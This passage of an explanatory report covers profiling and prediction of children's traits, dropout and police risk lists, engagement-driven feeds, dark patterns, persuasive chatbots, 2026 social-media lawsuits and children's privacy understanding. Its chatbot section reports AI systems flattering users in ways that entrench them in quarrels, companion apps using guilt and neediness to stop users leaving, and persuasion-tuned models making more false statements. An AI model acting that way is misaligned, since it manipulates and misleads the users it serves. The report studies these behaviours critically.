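Later work found similar limits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which social media data predicted the five main personality traits with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and actual income for 2,623 Americans. At a correlation of 0.4, predictions account for about 16 per cent of the variation between people. Such predictions are useful to an advertiser choosing among a million strangers, but a teacher would learn very little from them about one pupil.

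### What language models add

The Facebook model needed thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, needs only a person's text and an instruction to guess their traits. If a girl writes that her best friend has ignored her "since the P7 residential", a reader who knows that P7 is the last year of Scottish primary school can work out that she probably lives in Scotland and is eleven or twelve, though she mentioned neither her country nor her age. Language models are trained on enough text to make the same inference, and can do so for a million messages overnight.

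*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of language models' ability to infer personal attributes from text. It found that models could do this on a scale that had not been possible before. Neither removing names and other identifying details with standard anonymisation tools nor training models to behave well prevented it. The researchers also studied chatbots that use harmless-looking questions to draw out personal information.

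Photographs can also reveal where people have been. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes a craze in April 2025 for uploading pictures of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the location. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) explores a less obvious source of personal information, the adverts that websites show a person. Advertisers use profiles to decide who sees which adverts, so someone who can see a person's adverts can try to infer that person's profile.

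Many of these tests were easier than real life. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), researchers often used tidy text or images chosen because they contained personal clues, whereas most online activity is noisy and reveals little. But models have improved a great deal since the first tests, and a chatbot's regular users give it much better material than strangers' scattered posts provide. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that sensitive details from ordinary chats can reveal something unexpected when combined, and that leaks can build up over time. One question from Ella about her friend may not show that she is lonely, but thirty such questions over a winter probably would.

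### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a more accurate model makes many mistakes when the trait it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils, or 5 per cent, are at serious risk of dropping out. A model that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other pupils would flag 40 pupils correctly and 95 wrongly.

| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
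|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 pupils and is wrong about 95 of them, or 70 per cent. Most of its flags are wrong because it flags a tenth of the 950 pupils without the trait, while only 50 pupils have the trait. Statisticians call the share of pupils with the trait, here 5 per cent, the base rate. If the base rate were 1 per cent, the same detector would flag 8 pupils correctly and 99 wrongly. If it were 50 per cent, the detector would flag 400 correctly and 50 wrongly.

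A seller could truthfully say that this detector classifies 89.5 per cent of pupils correctly, but flagging nobody would classify 95 per cent correctly. On the test with pairs that Kosinski and colleagues used, the detector would score about 93 per cent (an AUC of about 0.93) if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width. A detector can therefore have a very good AUC even when most of the pupils it flags are flagged wrongly.

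A list like this may still be useful to an advertiser. An advertiser trying to reach the 50 pupils would be right 5 per cent of the time by picking at random and nearly 30 per cent of the time by using the detector, which is almost six times better. The 95 pupils wrongly flagged just see an advert that doesn't interest them. So companies can make money from profiles that are wrong about most individuals. In a school, a false alarm matters little if the flag leads to a friendly chat with a tutor, but much more if it goes to the police.

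### Wisconsin's dropout scores

About half of US public schools had some form of early-warning system by 2015. These programs estimate which pupils are likely to leave school without a diploma, so that staff can help them in time. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) began running a statewide program, the Dropout Early Warning System, in 2012.

Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how DEWS scored each pupil in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15, from 0 to 100. The score was the percentage of similar pupils in earlier years who had finished high school on time. The calculation used attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the pupil's school and demographic details, including race and family income. A pupil counted as high risk if the score stayed below 78.5 even after adding the margin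 of error, usually about 3 points.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils did, as did 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The system sorted pupils fairly well (AUC 0.80), but most of those it called high risk graduated on time anyway.

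About 11 per cent of pupils got the high-risk label. In a group of 1,000, that is about 110 pupils, of whom roughly 75 finished on time and 35 did not. The low-risk group was much larger, so it also included about 25 pupils who did not finish on time.

A score of 75 means that three in four similar pupils will graduate, so "high risk" never meant "will drop out", and in one sense the 75 weren't mistakes. But a busy teacher could easily read the label as a prediction that a pupil would drop out, and the scores also underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of white pupils with a score of about 35 graduated, while pupils of other races with the same real chance of graduating had scores closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped white pupils before others who needed help just as much.

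This complicates the most common complaint about the system, that it labelled children of colour as failures. A 2023 investigation by the news organisation The Markup concluded that the algorithms didn't work and might make teachers see these pupils more negatively. But a model can give more Black pupils a worrying score and still understate their need for help compared with white pupils at the same risk, because Black pupils in Wisconsin graduate on time much less often than white pupils (75 per cent against 94 per cent in 2019–20).

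Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped pupils by comparing those just below the threshold with those just above it. These pupils are nearly identical, so any sizeable difference in their results probably comes from the label. Those with the label were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the uncertainty ranged from 2 points less likely to 12 points more likely, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives one reason the effect is hard to determine, which is that DPI did not prescribe what schools should do about a score or systematically record what they did.

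Wisconsin DPI defended the system in a statement on PBS Wisconsin, describing the use of past results to predict the future as a way to change course in time. It also told schools to treat the score as a starting point and combine it with what they knew about the pupil. In October 2023 it withdrew the data. In its letter to school districts, DPI called this a "pause" to explore tools that meet current needs, and did not admit fault.

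The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) published a response from a young person who had gone to school on the north side of Milwaukee. The writer was shocked that an algorithm used race to predict pupils' futures, and thought the state should use the information to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Perdomo and colleagues found statistical support for focusing on schools. They calculated that choosing whom to help by school and district alone would have worked as well as individual scores, because pupils' surroundings predicted so much. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and Wisconsin could have identified those schools without scoring any child. The researchers warn that their result may not hold in places with a very different make-up, such as New York City.

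### Pasco County's list of children

The Sheriff's Office in Pasco County, Florida, used school records in a system for predicting crime. Neil Bedi and Kathleen McGrory of the Tampa Bay Times reported in November 2020 that the office kept a secret list of 420 children who, according to its manual, could "fall into a life of crime".

The office combined the school district's early-warning data on grades, attendance and behaviour with child-welfare files and its own police records. It rated each child "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical" in 16 categories. A single D on a report card was enough for an "at risk" rating, as was missing school three times in a quarter, having been abused or having seen violence at home. The schools involved had more than 30,000 pupils. Nobody told the children on the list or their parents, and the schools superintendent, Kurt Browning, did not know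 the office used school data this way.

The Sheriff's Office replied that it used the list only to offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes for children in need. It also said the list was meant to identify children at risk of truancy, self-harm or becoming victims. The manual mentioned none of those aims and encouraged officers in schools to look for "the seeds of criminal activity".

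By April 2021 the office was giving a different account, which the Associated Press reported in *Federal investigators to probe Pasco County school policing plan* (Florida Politics). The office said it started with some 20,000 pupils whom the school district had flagged as at risk, and narrowed them to about 330 who had also had dealings with the police. It also said it added only children who had committed a crime. In *Florida sheriff, school board revise plan to access student data amid investigation* (ClickOrlando, 2021), Sheriff Chris Nocco said his office had "never relied on grades, attendance or school discipline" to label a child a future criminal.

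This is hard to reconcile with the manual. Florida's Second District Court of Appeal, in *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County* (2025), listed the manual's criteria, which included letter grades, absences, discipline referrals and the number of times a child had been the victim of a crime. The court noted that the office could single someone out without a conviction. Deputies may have ignored parts of their own manual, but the office fought for about two years to keep the records behind the list secret, and the court ruled that it had done so unlawfully.

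Browning at first said he did not find the arrangement concerning. In May 2021 the district and the sheriff agreed to end school officers' access to pupils' data, though an analyst in the Sheriff's Office kept some access. Browning called the issue a "distraction" and said the district had done nothing "nefarious". The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, had already concluded that the sheriff's use of the records broke federal privacy law and the office's contract with the school board.

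The office ended its wider "intelligence-led policing" programme in spring 2023. In December 2024 the sheriff settled a lawsuit over a separate list of "prolific offenders", some of them under 18, whose homes deputies had repeatedly visited. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the law firm that represented the families, reports that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. The admission concerns the home visits, not the list of schoolchildren.

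No one knows how often the school list was wrong, because that would require counting how many of the children later committed serious crimes. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, told the Tampa Bay Times that the links between childhood trauma and crime are "extremely weak". He expected that the vast majority of children picked out in this way would never get into serious trouble. The base-rate arithmetic leads to the same conclusion, because serious crime is so rare. Even a careful count might make the list look more accurate than it was, because officers who watch certain children more closely will also catch them more often.

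## Can these systems change what young people think and do?

The software behind a feed can detect within seconds that a prediction about a child is wrong, whereas an officer in Pasco County who read a child's rating had no quick way to check it. If the software predicts that Ella likes ponies and she scrolls past the next three pony videos, it lowers that estimate and tries something else. It can start with an inaccurate profile because it repeatedly measures what the user does, predicts what will get a response, presents it, and measures again.

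At least four mechanisms work this way.

| Mechanism | Measure | Predict | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds | Pauses, likes, replies | Which post will hold this user | The likeliest posts, in order |
| Interface design | How long randomly chosen groups of users stay | Which version of a screen or notification keeps more people | The winning version, usually to everyone |
| Targeted advertising | Clicks, purchases, inferred traits | Who will respond to an advert | The advert, to those people |
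| Chatbots | The user's messages, ratings and return visits | Which reply the user will accept or enjoy | That reply |

Good evidence for one mechanism says little about another, and most of the careful experiments recruited adults.

### Feeds that learn what holds attention

A typical app shows Ella videos it predicts she will keep watching, plus a few unlike anything she has watched, because otherwise it could not detect that she likes drumming. If she stops to watch sad videos at bedtime, the app ranks them higher, and nobody at the company has to decide that a twelve-year-old should see them then.

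In a notorious test of how a feed affects its readers, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012 (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). The software hid a share of friends' posts containing a positive word from some users, and a share of those containing a negative word from others. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Measured against the ordinary variation between people, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists usually call a small effect.

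The experiment measured word use, so it can't show that anyone felt sadder. People may avoid sounding cheerful when their friends don't. Kramer and colleagues argued that even a tiny effect matters across hundreds of millions of users. That is true of the total, but it doesn't show how much any one user is affected. The public anger was mostly about consent. Facebook had relied on its general terms of use, and the journal later published an expression of concern about whether users had been able to opt out. The paper gave no separate results for teenagers.

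Later experiments changed the ranking itself. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual feed of randomly chosen adults with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Over three months, Facebook users with the newest-first feed spent roughly a fifth less time on the platform than those who kept the usual feed, but the two groups' political attitudes hardly differed. Critics pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its normal ranking during the election, so the comparison may not reflect normal conditions.

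An experiment on X suggests another reason for the weak result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 American users to a feed with the algorithm on or off for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' views on some political questions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Users on the algorithmic feed had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after the algorithm was switched off. If that explanation is right, an experiment that only turns ranking off will miss influence that has already happened.

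For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US campaign, without the platform's help. Seeing hostile political content less often for ten days made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing it more often made them about 2 points colder. The change is modest, but ten days is a short time.

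All of these were adults, but Meta has done its own research on teenagers, which Reuters reported in October 2025. Meta asked 1,149 teenagers on Instagram how they felt about their bodies and then looked at what the app had shown them. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, content close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others. Meta's researchers noted that they could not tell which came first. The feed may have made these teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have stopped at such posts and been shown more of them. The second possibility is also worrying, because the feed is designed to show people more of what they stop at.

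### Screens refined by testing

Interface design covers everything around the content, such as whether the next video starts by itself, when the phone buzzes and how many presses it takes to say no. Companies refine these details with A/B tests, in which they show two versions to two random groups of users and keep the one that does better on their chosen measure. Medical researchers test drugs the same way, except that people in A/B tests rarely know they are taking part.

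Jackson Shuttleworth, who led the team behind streaks at Duolingo, said in 2024 that the company had run more than 600 experiments on them in four years. A streak is the number of consecutive days on which someone has used the app, and it falls to zero after a missed day. Losing a 200-day streak feels like a loss, even though the user still has the French they learned. The pressure to keep a streak going may do a pupil some good in a language app. Snapchat applies it to messages between friends, so a child who wants to stop also has to let a friend down.

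Few of the companies' results become public, but one that did suggests that a tool meant to reduce use can have little effect. Kentucky sued TikTok in 2024, and Kentucky Public Radio and NPR published passages of the state's complaint that had been poorly blacked out. The passages described a test of the reminder that appears after an hour of watching. Teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said that the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly and out of context.

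Stronger limits have a larger effect. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their own future use. Those people cut their time on social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, without being paid to do so. The researchers estimated that self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people themselves wanted, accounted for about 31 per cent of social media use. Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) asked some of 76 Netflix users to turn off autoplay. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* reports that these people watched less per day and in shorter sittings. The sample is small and again adult, but the direction of the result is unsurprising.

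Deceptive design, often called "dark patterns", gets people to agree to something they would refuse if the choice were presented plainly. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered almost 2,000 American adults a plan to protect them against identity theft. When the buttons read "accept" and "decline", 11 per cent accepted. When a mild version labelled acceptance as recommended and made refusal take extra steps, 26 per cent accepted. When an aggressive version also made people sit through several screens of warnings before they could refuse, 42 per cent accepted. Less educated participants were more likely to be swayed by the mild version. These effects are much larger than any that feeds have had on opinions, perhaps because pressing a button commits people to so little.

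Designers use similar techniques on children too young to read a warning. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) found manipulative features, such as a character who looks upset when the child stops playing, in about four in five of 133 apps used by 160 American children aged three to five. The study did not test whether these features worked. Games with older players provide better evidence that such designs cost families money. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using a confusing button layout that led players, many of them children, to buy things with a single unintended press.

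### Adverts matched to moods and personalities

An advertiser starts by choosing an audience. The platform shows the advert to some of that audience, records who clicks or buys, and looks for more people like them. The worry is that the platform could also pick the moment when a person is easiest to persuade.

In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a 23-page document that two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, it described how Facebook could use posts, photographs and activity to work out when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". The document covered 6.4 million young Australians and New Zealanders at school, at university or in their first jobs. Facebook replied that it had no tools to target people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis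 to target adverts. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

So the document shows that staff thought advertisers would find the idea attractive, but not that any advert reached a teenager because she was sad, or that such an advert would have worked. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate committee in 2025 that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers at such moments, but Meta denied it.

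The best-known evidence that psychological targeting works comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which tested real Facebook adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers could not see anyone's personality, so they relied on the kind of link between Likes and traits that Kosinski had found earlier. They aimed one set of adverts at people who had liked pages popular with extraverts and another at people who had liked pages popular with introverts. In the largest test, for a British beauty retailer, women aged 18 to 40 saw either a lively advert about dancing or a quiet one with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women whose advert matched their presumed personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those whose advert did not.

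The 50 per cent increase in purchases was from a very low base. About 3.1 million women saw these adverts and 390 bought anything. That is very roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 women who saw a matching advert and 10 per 100,000 who saw a mismatched one. The difference would be useful to the shop, but nearly all the women in both groups bought nothing.

The comparison may not be fair. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) explained why in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. The researchers chose a broad audience for each advert, but Facebook's software chose who in that audience saw it, favouring people it expected to respond. Suppose the lively advert got its first few clicks from keen shoppers. Facebook might then have shown it to more of them, and sales would have risen whether or not the advert suited their personalities. Assigning people to adverts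 at random would have avoided this problem. Matz and colleagues replied that it was highly unlikely to explain why matching helped both personality types across different products. They may well be right, but the study can't rule the problem out, and its exact figures aren't very reliable.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran randomised tests of political targeting, using surveys of American adults to work out which message suited which kind of person. In one study, messages chosen this way were at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives, though mainly on one of the two policies tested. Adding a second or third fact about each person brought no further gain, so a campaign that knows someone's party may gain little from knowing more about them.

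### Chatbots that answer back

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections and adapt each reply to what they have just said. Its developer may also train it on the replies that users rated highly or kept answering, so the next version produces more replies like those.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much chatbots could sway voters before real elections. In the United States, 2,306 adults discussed the presidential candidates with a chatbot that openly favoured one of them. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were closer to 10 points. Even the American shifts compare well with the usual effect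 of political adverts.

A chatbot may be more persuasive when it has personal information about its target. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 American adults debate either a person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

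A much larger experiment found that personalisation added very little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. A conversation with a strong model moved people's views by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, but personalising it added less than half a point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it to pack its replies with facts and evidence also made it much more persuasive. The more persuasive models also made more false statements.

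The larger study is the better guide, and its result doesn't fit lessons that treat profiling as the source of all influence. A pupil who tells a chatbot nothing about herself can still be persuaded by the many plausible facts it gives her. But both experiments lasted only minutes and gave the models little information about the participants. Neither tested a companion chatbot that has read a teenager's messages every night for months, which is the case that worries parents.

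Persuasive AI can do good as well as harm. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. A further conversation that corrected the false claims undid the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory. All these tests used models that are old by the end of 2026, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

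Chatbots may affect everyday decisions more than political views. Ella asked one what to do about a friend who had stopped replying. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conversations of this kind in experiments with 1,604 adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. People who discussed a quarrel with a model that took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were keener to use the model again. A company that trains its model on such ratings will therefore make it more flattering, even without intending to.

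The makers of companion apps, which offer an invented friend or partner, have a further reason to keep people talking, since many earn money from subscriptions or time spent. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who chats for a while and then says goodbye, 1,200 times across six popular apps. In 37 per cent of cases the companion used tactics to prolong the conversation, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that it had something to show the user. One typical reply was "You're leaving already?" Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, never did this, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

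The researchers then tried such farewells on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones drew up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as a neutral farewell did, partly because hardly anyone keeps typing after a neutral one. People stayed out of curiosity and annoyance rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good, which gives a company that wants to keep its users in the long term a reason to drop them.

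Nobody has published a comparable experiment with children, though many use these products. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The survey defined companions broadly, so the figures include teenagers who ask a general chatbot for advice now and then.

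### What the American courts decided in 2026

The scientific evidence on minors is thin, so people often cite court cases instead. Thousands of young people, along with school districts and states, have sued social media companies over the design of their products. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts more than 3,000 cases in a joint proceeding in California's courts and over 3,000 more in a federal one. Judges pick a few as "bellwethers", test cases whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

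Only one individual's case had produced a verdict by early November. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued over features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. On 25 March, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Damages came to $6 million, 70 per cent of it from Meta. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quoted Meta's response that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta has appealed.

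That finding is about one woman. In a Californian civil case, nine of twelve jurors must think a claim more likely true than not, and a substantial factor need not be the only or main cause. A scientist asks how much a feature changes outcomes across many children, and would want to compare them with similar children who did not have it. The jury could not observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram. One juror also said that the jury wanted the companies "to feel it", which is a proper purpose of punitive damages but does not measure the effect of their products.

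The day before, a New Mexico jury had decided a different question, the state's claim that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because they contributed to a youth mental health crisis and facilitated the sexual exploitation of children, according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Most of the $567 million is to pay for treatment. The order also limits teenagers' monthly use of Facebook and Instagram in the state, but PBS notes that nobody knows yet how well such measures would protect them. Meta said it would appeal.

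The largest case ended without a verdict in August, when Meta settled with 47 states. A federal jury in Oakland had begun to hear four states' claims that Meta designed features to addict children, and the head of Instagram had just started to testify. Reports of the sum vary because Meta owes about $12 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, according to TechSpot. Teenagers will get a daily time limit that only a parent can lift and, according to IAPP, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

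Other test cases ended before a jury could decide them. A Kentucky school district settled with all four companies it had sued. Two young plaintiffs dropped their claims against Meta in July and August, and Meta said that one of them had a serious mental health condition before using social media. Two more settled with Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube in the autumn. These outcomes don't show how strong the cases were, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid an unpredictable jury, and a plaintiff may drop a strong one to avoid weeks of questions about her private life. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person.

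The documents made public through the lawsuits may be more useful as evidence than the verdicts. Some only show attitudes, such as an internal chat quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), in which an employee wrote, "We're basically pushers". People joke about their work, and the remark contains no data. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, gave more useful testimony in Oakland. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports his account that Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their wellbeing. His account supports the claim that engagement was the target of the loop, though Béjar is a critic of the company.

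According to a court filing by school districts, made public in November 2025, Meta ran an experiment in 2020 called Project Mercury in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. The company says the method was flawed because participants already believed social media was bad for them. The objection is reasonable, since participants know they have stopped using Facebook, but it applies to every study of this type, including published ones that reached similar conclusions.

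### How strong is the influence?

The sceptics' best evidence comes from large surveys of teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed data on 355,358 young people in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, and some had apparently picked ways that gave frightening results. Orben and Przybylski ran all of these analyses and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about −0.06. In the same data, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing, and eating potatoes had one nearly as strong. Even this weak link might arise because unhappy teenagers use their phones more.

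Experiments with adults also show small average effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. The sample of more than 35,000 people was large enough to detect improvements in emotional state of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect came mostly from women aged 18 to 24, the group closest to the teenagers in the lawsuits.

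Sceptics also question the companies' claims about their own influence. Zuboff's theory requires that platforms can change behaviour reliably enough to sell the result. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow objected that the main claims for this power come from the firms that charge advertisers for it. He argued that Google and Facebook owe their power mostly to monopoly, and that finding people who already want a fridge is different from making them want one. Some evidence supports the sceptics. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that when eBay stopped buying search adverts in randomly chosen parts of the United States, sales barely changed, because most of the people who clicked would have come anyway.

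This criticism works well against claims that targeted adverts control people's minds, but less well against claims about feeds and interface design, because that evidence doesn't come from sales pitches. Guess and colleagues measured the extra time people spend on a ranked feed, and the time-limit figures in TikTok's documents were for its own staff. Companies can be very good at keeping people on a screen even if they are poor at changing what people want.

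The usual reply to the surveys is that an average can hide serious harm to a few people, and this is true. Suppose that 50 pupils in a school of 1,000 become much less happy, by a full standard deviation, and the other 950 don't change. The average falls by 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect in the deactivation experiment. A sceptic would call that effect trivial, even though 50 pupils had been seriously harmed.

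But the same average could also mean that everyone is very slightly less happy, so researchers have to follow individuals to tell which is true. For *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem* (2021), Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues sent 387 Dutch teenagers short questions several times a day for three weeks. For 88 per cent, social media use made little or no difference to self-esteem over the following hours. It went with higher self-esteem for 4 per cent and lower self-esteem for 8 per cent, or about two pupils in a class of 25. This supports the idea that children differ, but even the most affected teenagers had links of only about −0.2, so the study doesn't reveal a hidden group with very large effects. A three-week study of a few hundred volunteers would probably miss slow effects and the rarest and worst cases.

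Age seems to matter as well. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both at 19. The associations were small and don't prove that social media was the cause, but they make it risky to assume that a finding from adults applies to Ella, who is twelve.

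Better evidence is hard for outside researchers to get, because few ethics committees would let them expose children to a feed they suspect is harmful. The companies do not face this obstacle when testing whether a gentler design helps, and they already compare versions of their products on millions of accounts. Under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent auditor will assess how well the new limits on teenagers' accounts work.

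## What do children already understand about their data?

The most detailed British research on what children think happens to their data comes from a project at the London School of Economics (LSE). *Digital by Default* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri, 2020) describes 28 group discussions with 169 children aged 11 to 16 at six secondary schools in England, Wales and Scotland. The researchers found that children mostly think of privacy as something between people, and find it harder to see how it applies to schools and companies.

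### Privacy from people, schools and companies

The children in the LSE study managed their privacy from other people with some skill, untagging themselves in photographs, switching between accounts and giving false names to websites they didn't trust. The dangers they named were also people, such as stalkers, hackers and bullies. They could even reason about inferred data when it involved people they knew. Some pointed out that a distant friend might learn of a birthday party held without them by piecing together what others shared.

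Few children thought of school records as personal data until the researchers mentioned them. Then even the youngest could list their photographs, attendance and health information, as well as their fingerprints if the school used them to charge for lunch. They rarely worried about the school having this data. "They're my school, they're going to keep my data safe," said one boy of 11 or 12. His school probably did intend to keep it safe, but so did the schools whose data was exposed in the PowerSchool breach.

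Most of the children knew that companies aimed adverts at them, and that the adverts were related to their earlier searches. Few realised that companies use similar methods to choose much of the other content they see. Most were surprised that services record details such as the type of device or the time spent on a page, or that these details are valuable to companies. A child like Ella would probably know that she had given the app a photograph of her dog, but not that it had recorded her forty-second pause.

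The researchers used a "ladder approach", starting with open questions about the apps children used and only later bringing up profiling and other unfamiliar subjects. The children therefore talked about stalkers without prompting from the researchers. But at first they assumed that the discussion was about "e-safety", the lessons in which British schools warn pupils about strangers and bullying, so the finding may reflect what schools had taught as much as how children naturally think. The study also can't show what share of British children hold a particular belief, because the schools chose the participants from among volunteers and pupils in a group can copy one another.

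Children may find companies and schools "harder to see" because they never think about them or because they can't understand them. With school records, the problem seems to be mostly that children don't think about them, since during the discussions they worked out for themselves that a theft of these records could have serious consequences. Combining data from many sources into one profile remained too complicated for them, as Stoilova and colleagues think it is for most adults.

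The project's earlier report, *Children's data and privacy online* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri, 2019), reviews 105 sources selected from 9,119 found in 19 databases. Most dealt with privacy between people and with data given, and hardly any considered inferred data. The review therefore can't confirm that children understand inferred data poorly, because so few researchers had asked them about it. The project also ran three "child juries", with 18 children in all, who judged online privacy resources and the project's recommendations, so the juries are better evidence of what help children want than of what they know.

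### What changes with age

According to the LSE review, children aged five to seven are beginning to understand secrets, but they tend to find being tracked by a trusted adult helpful. There is little research on how children this age understand companies.

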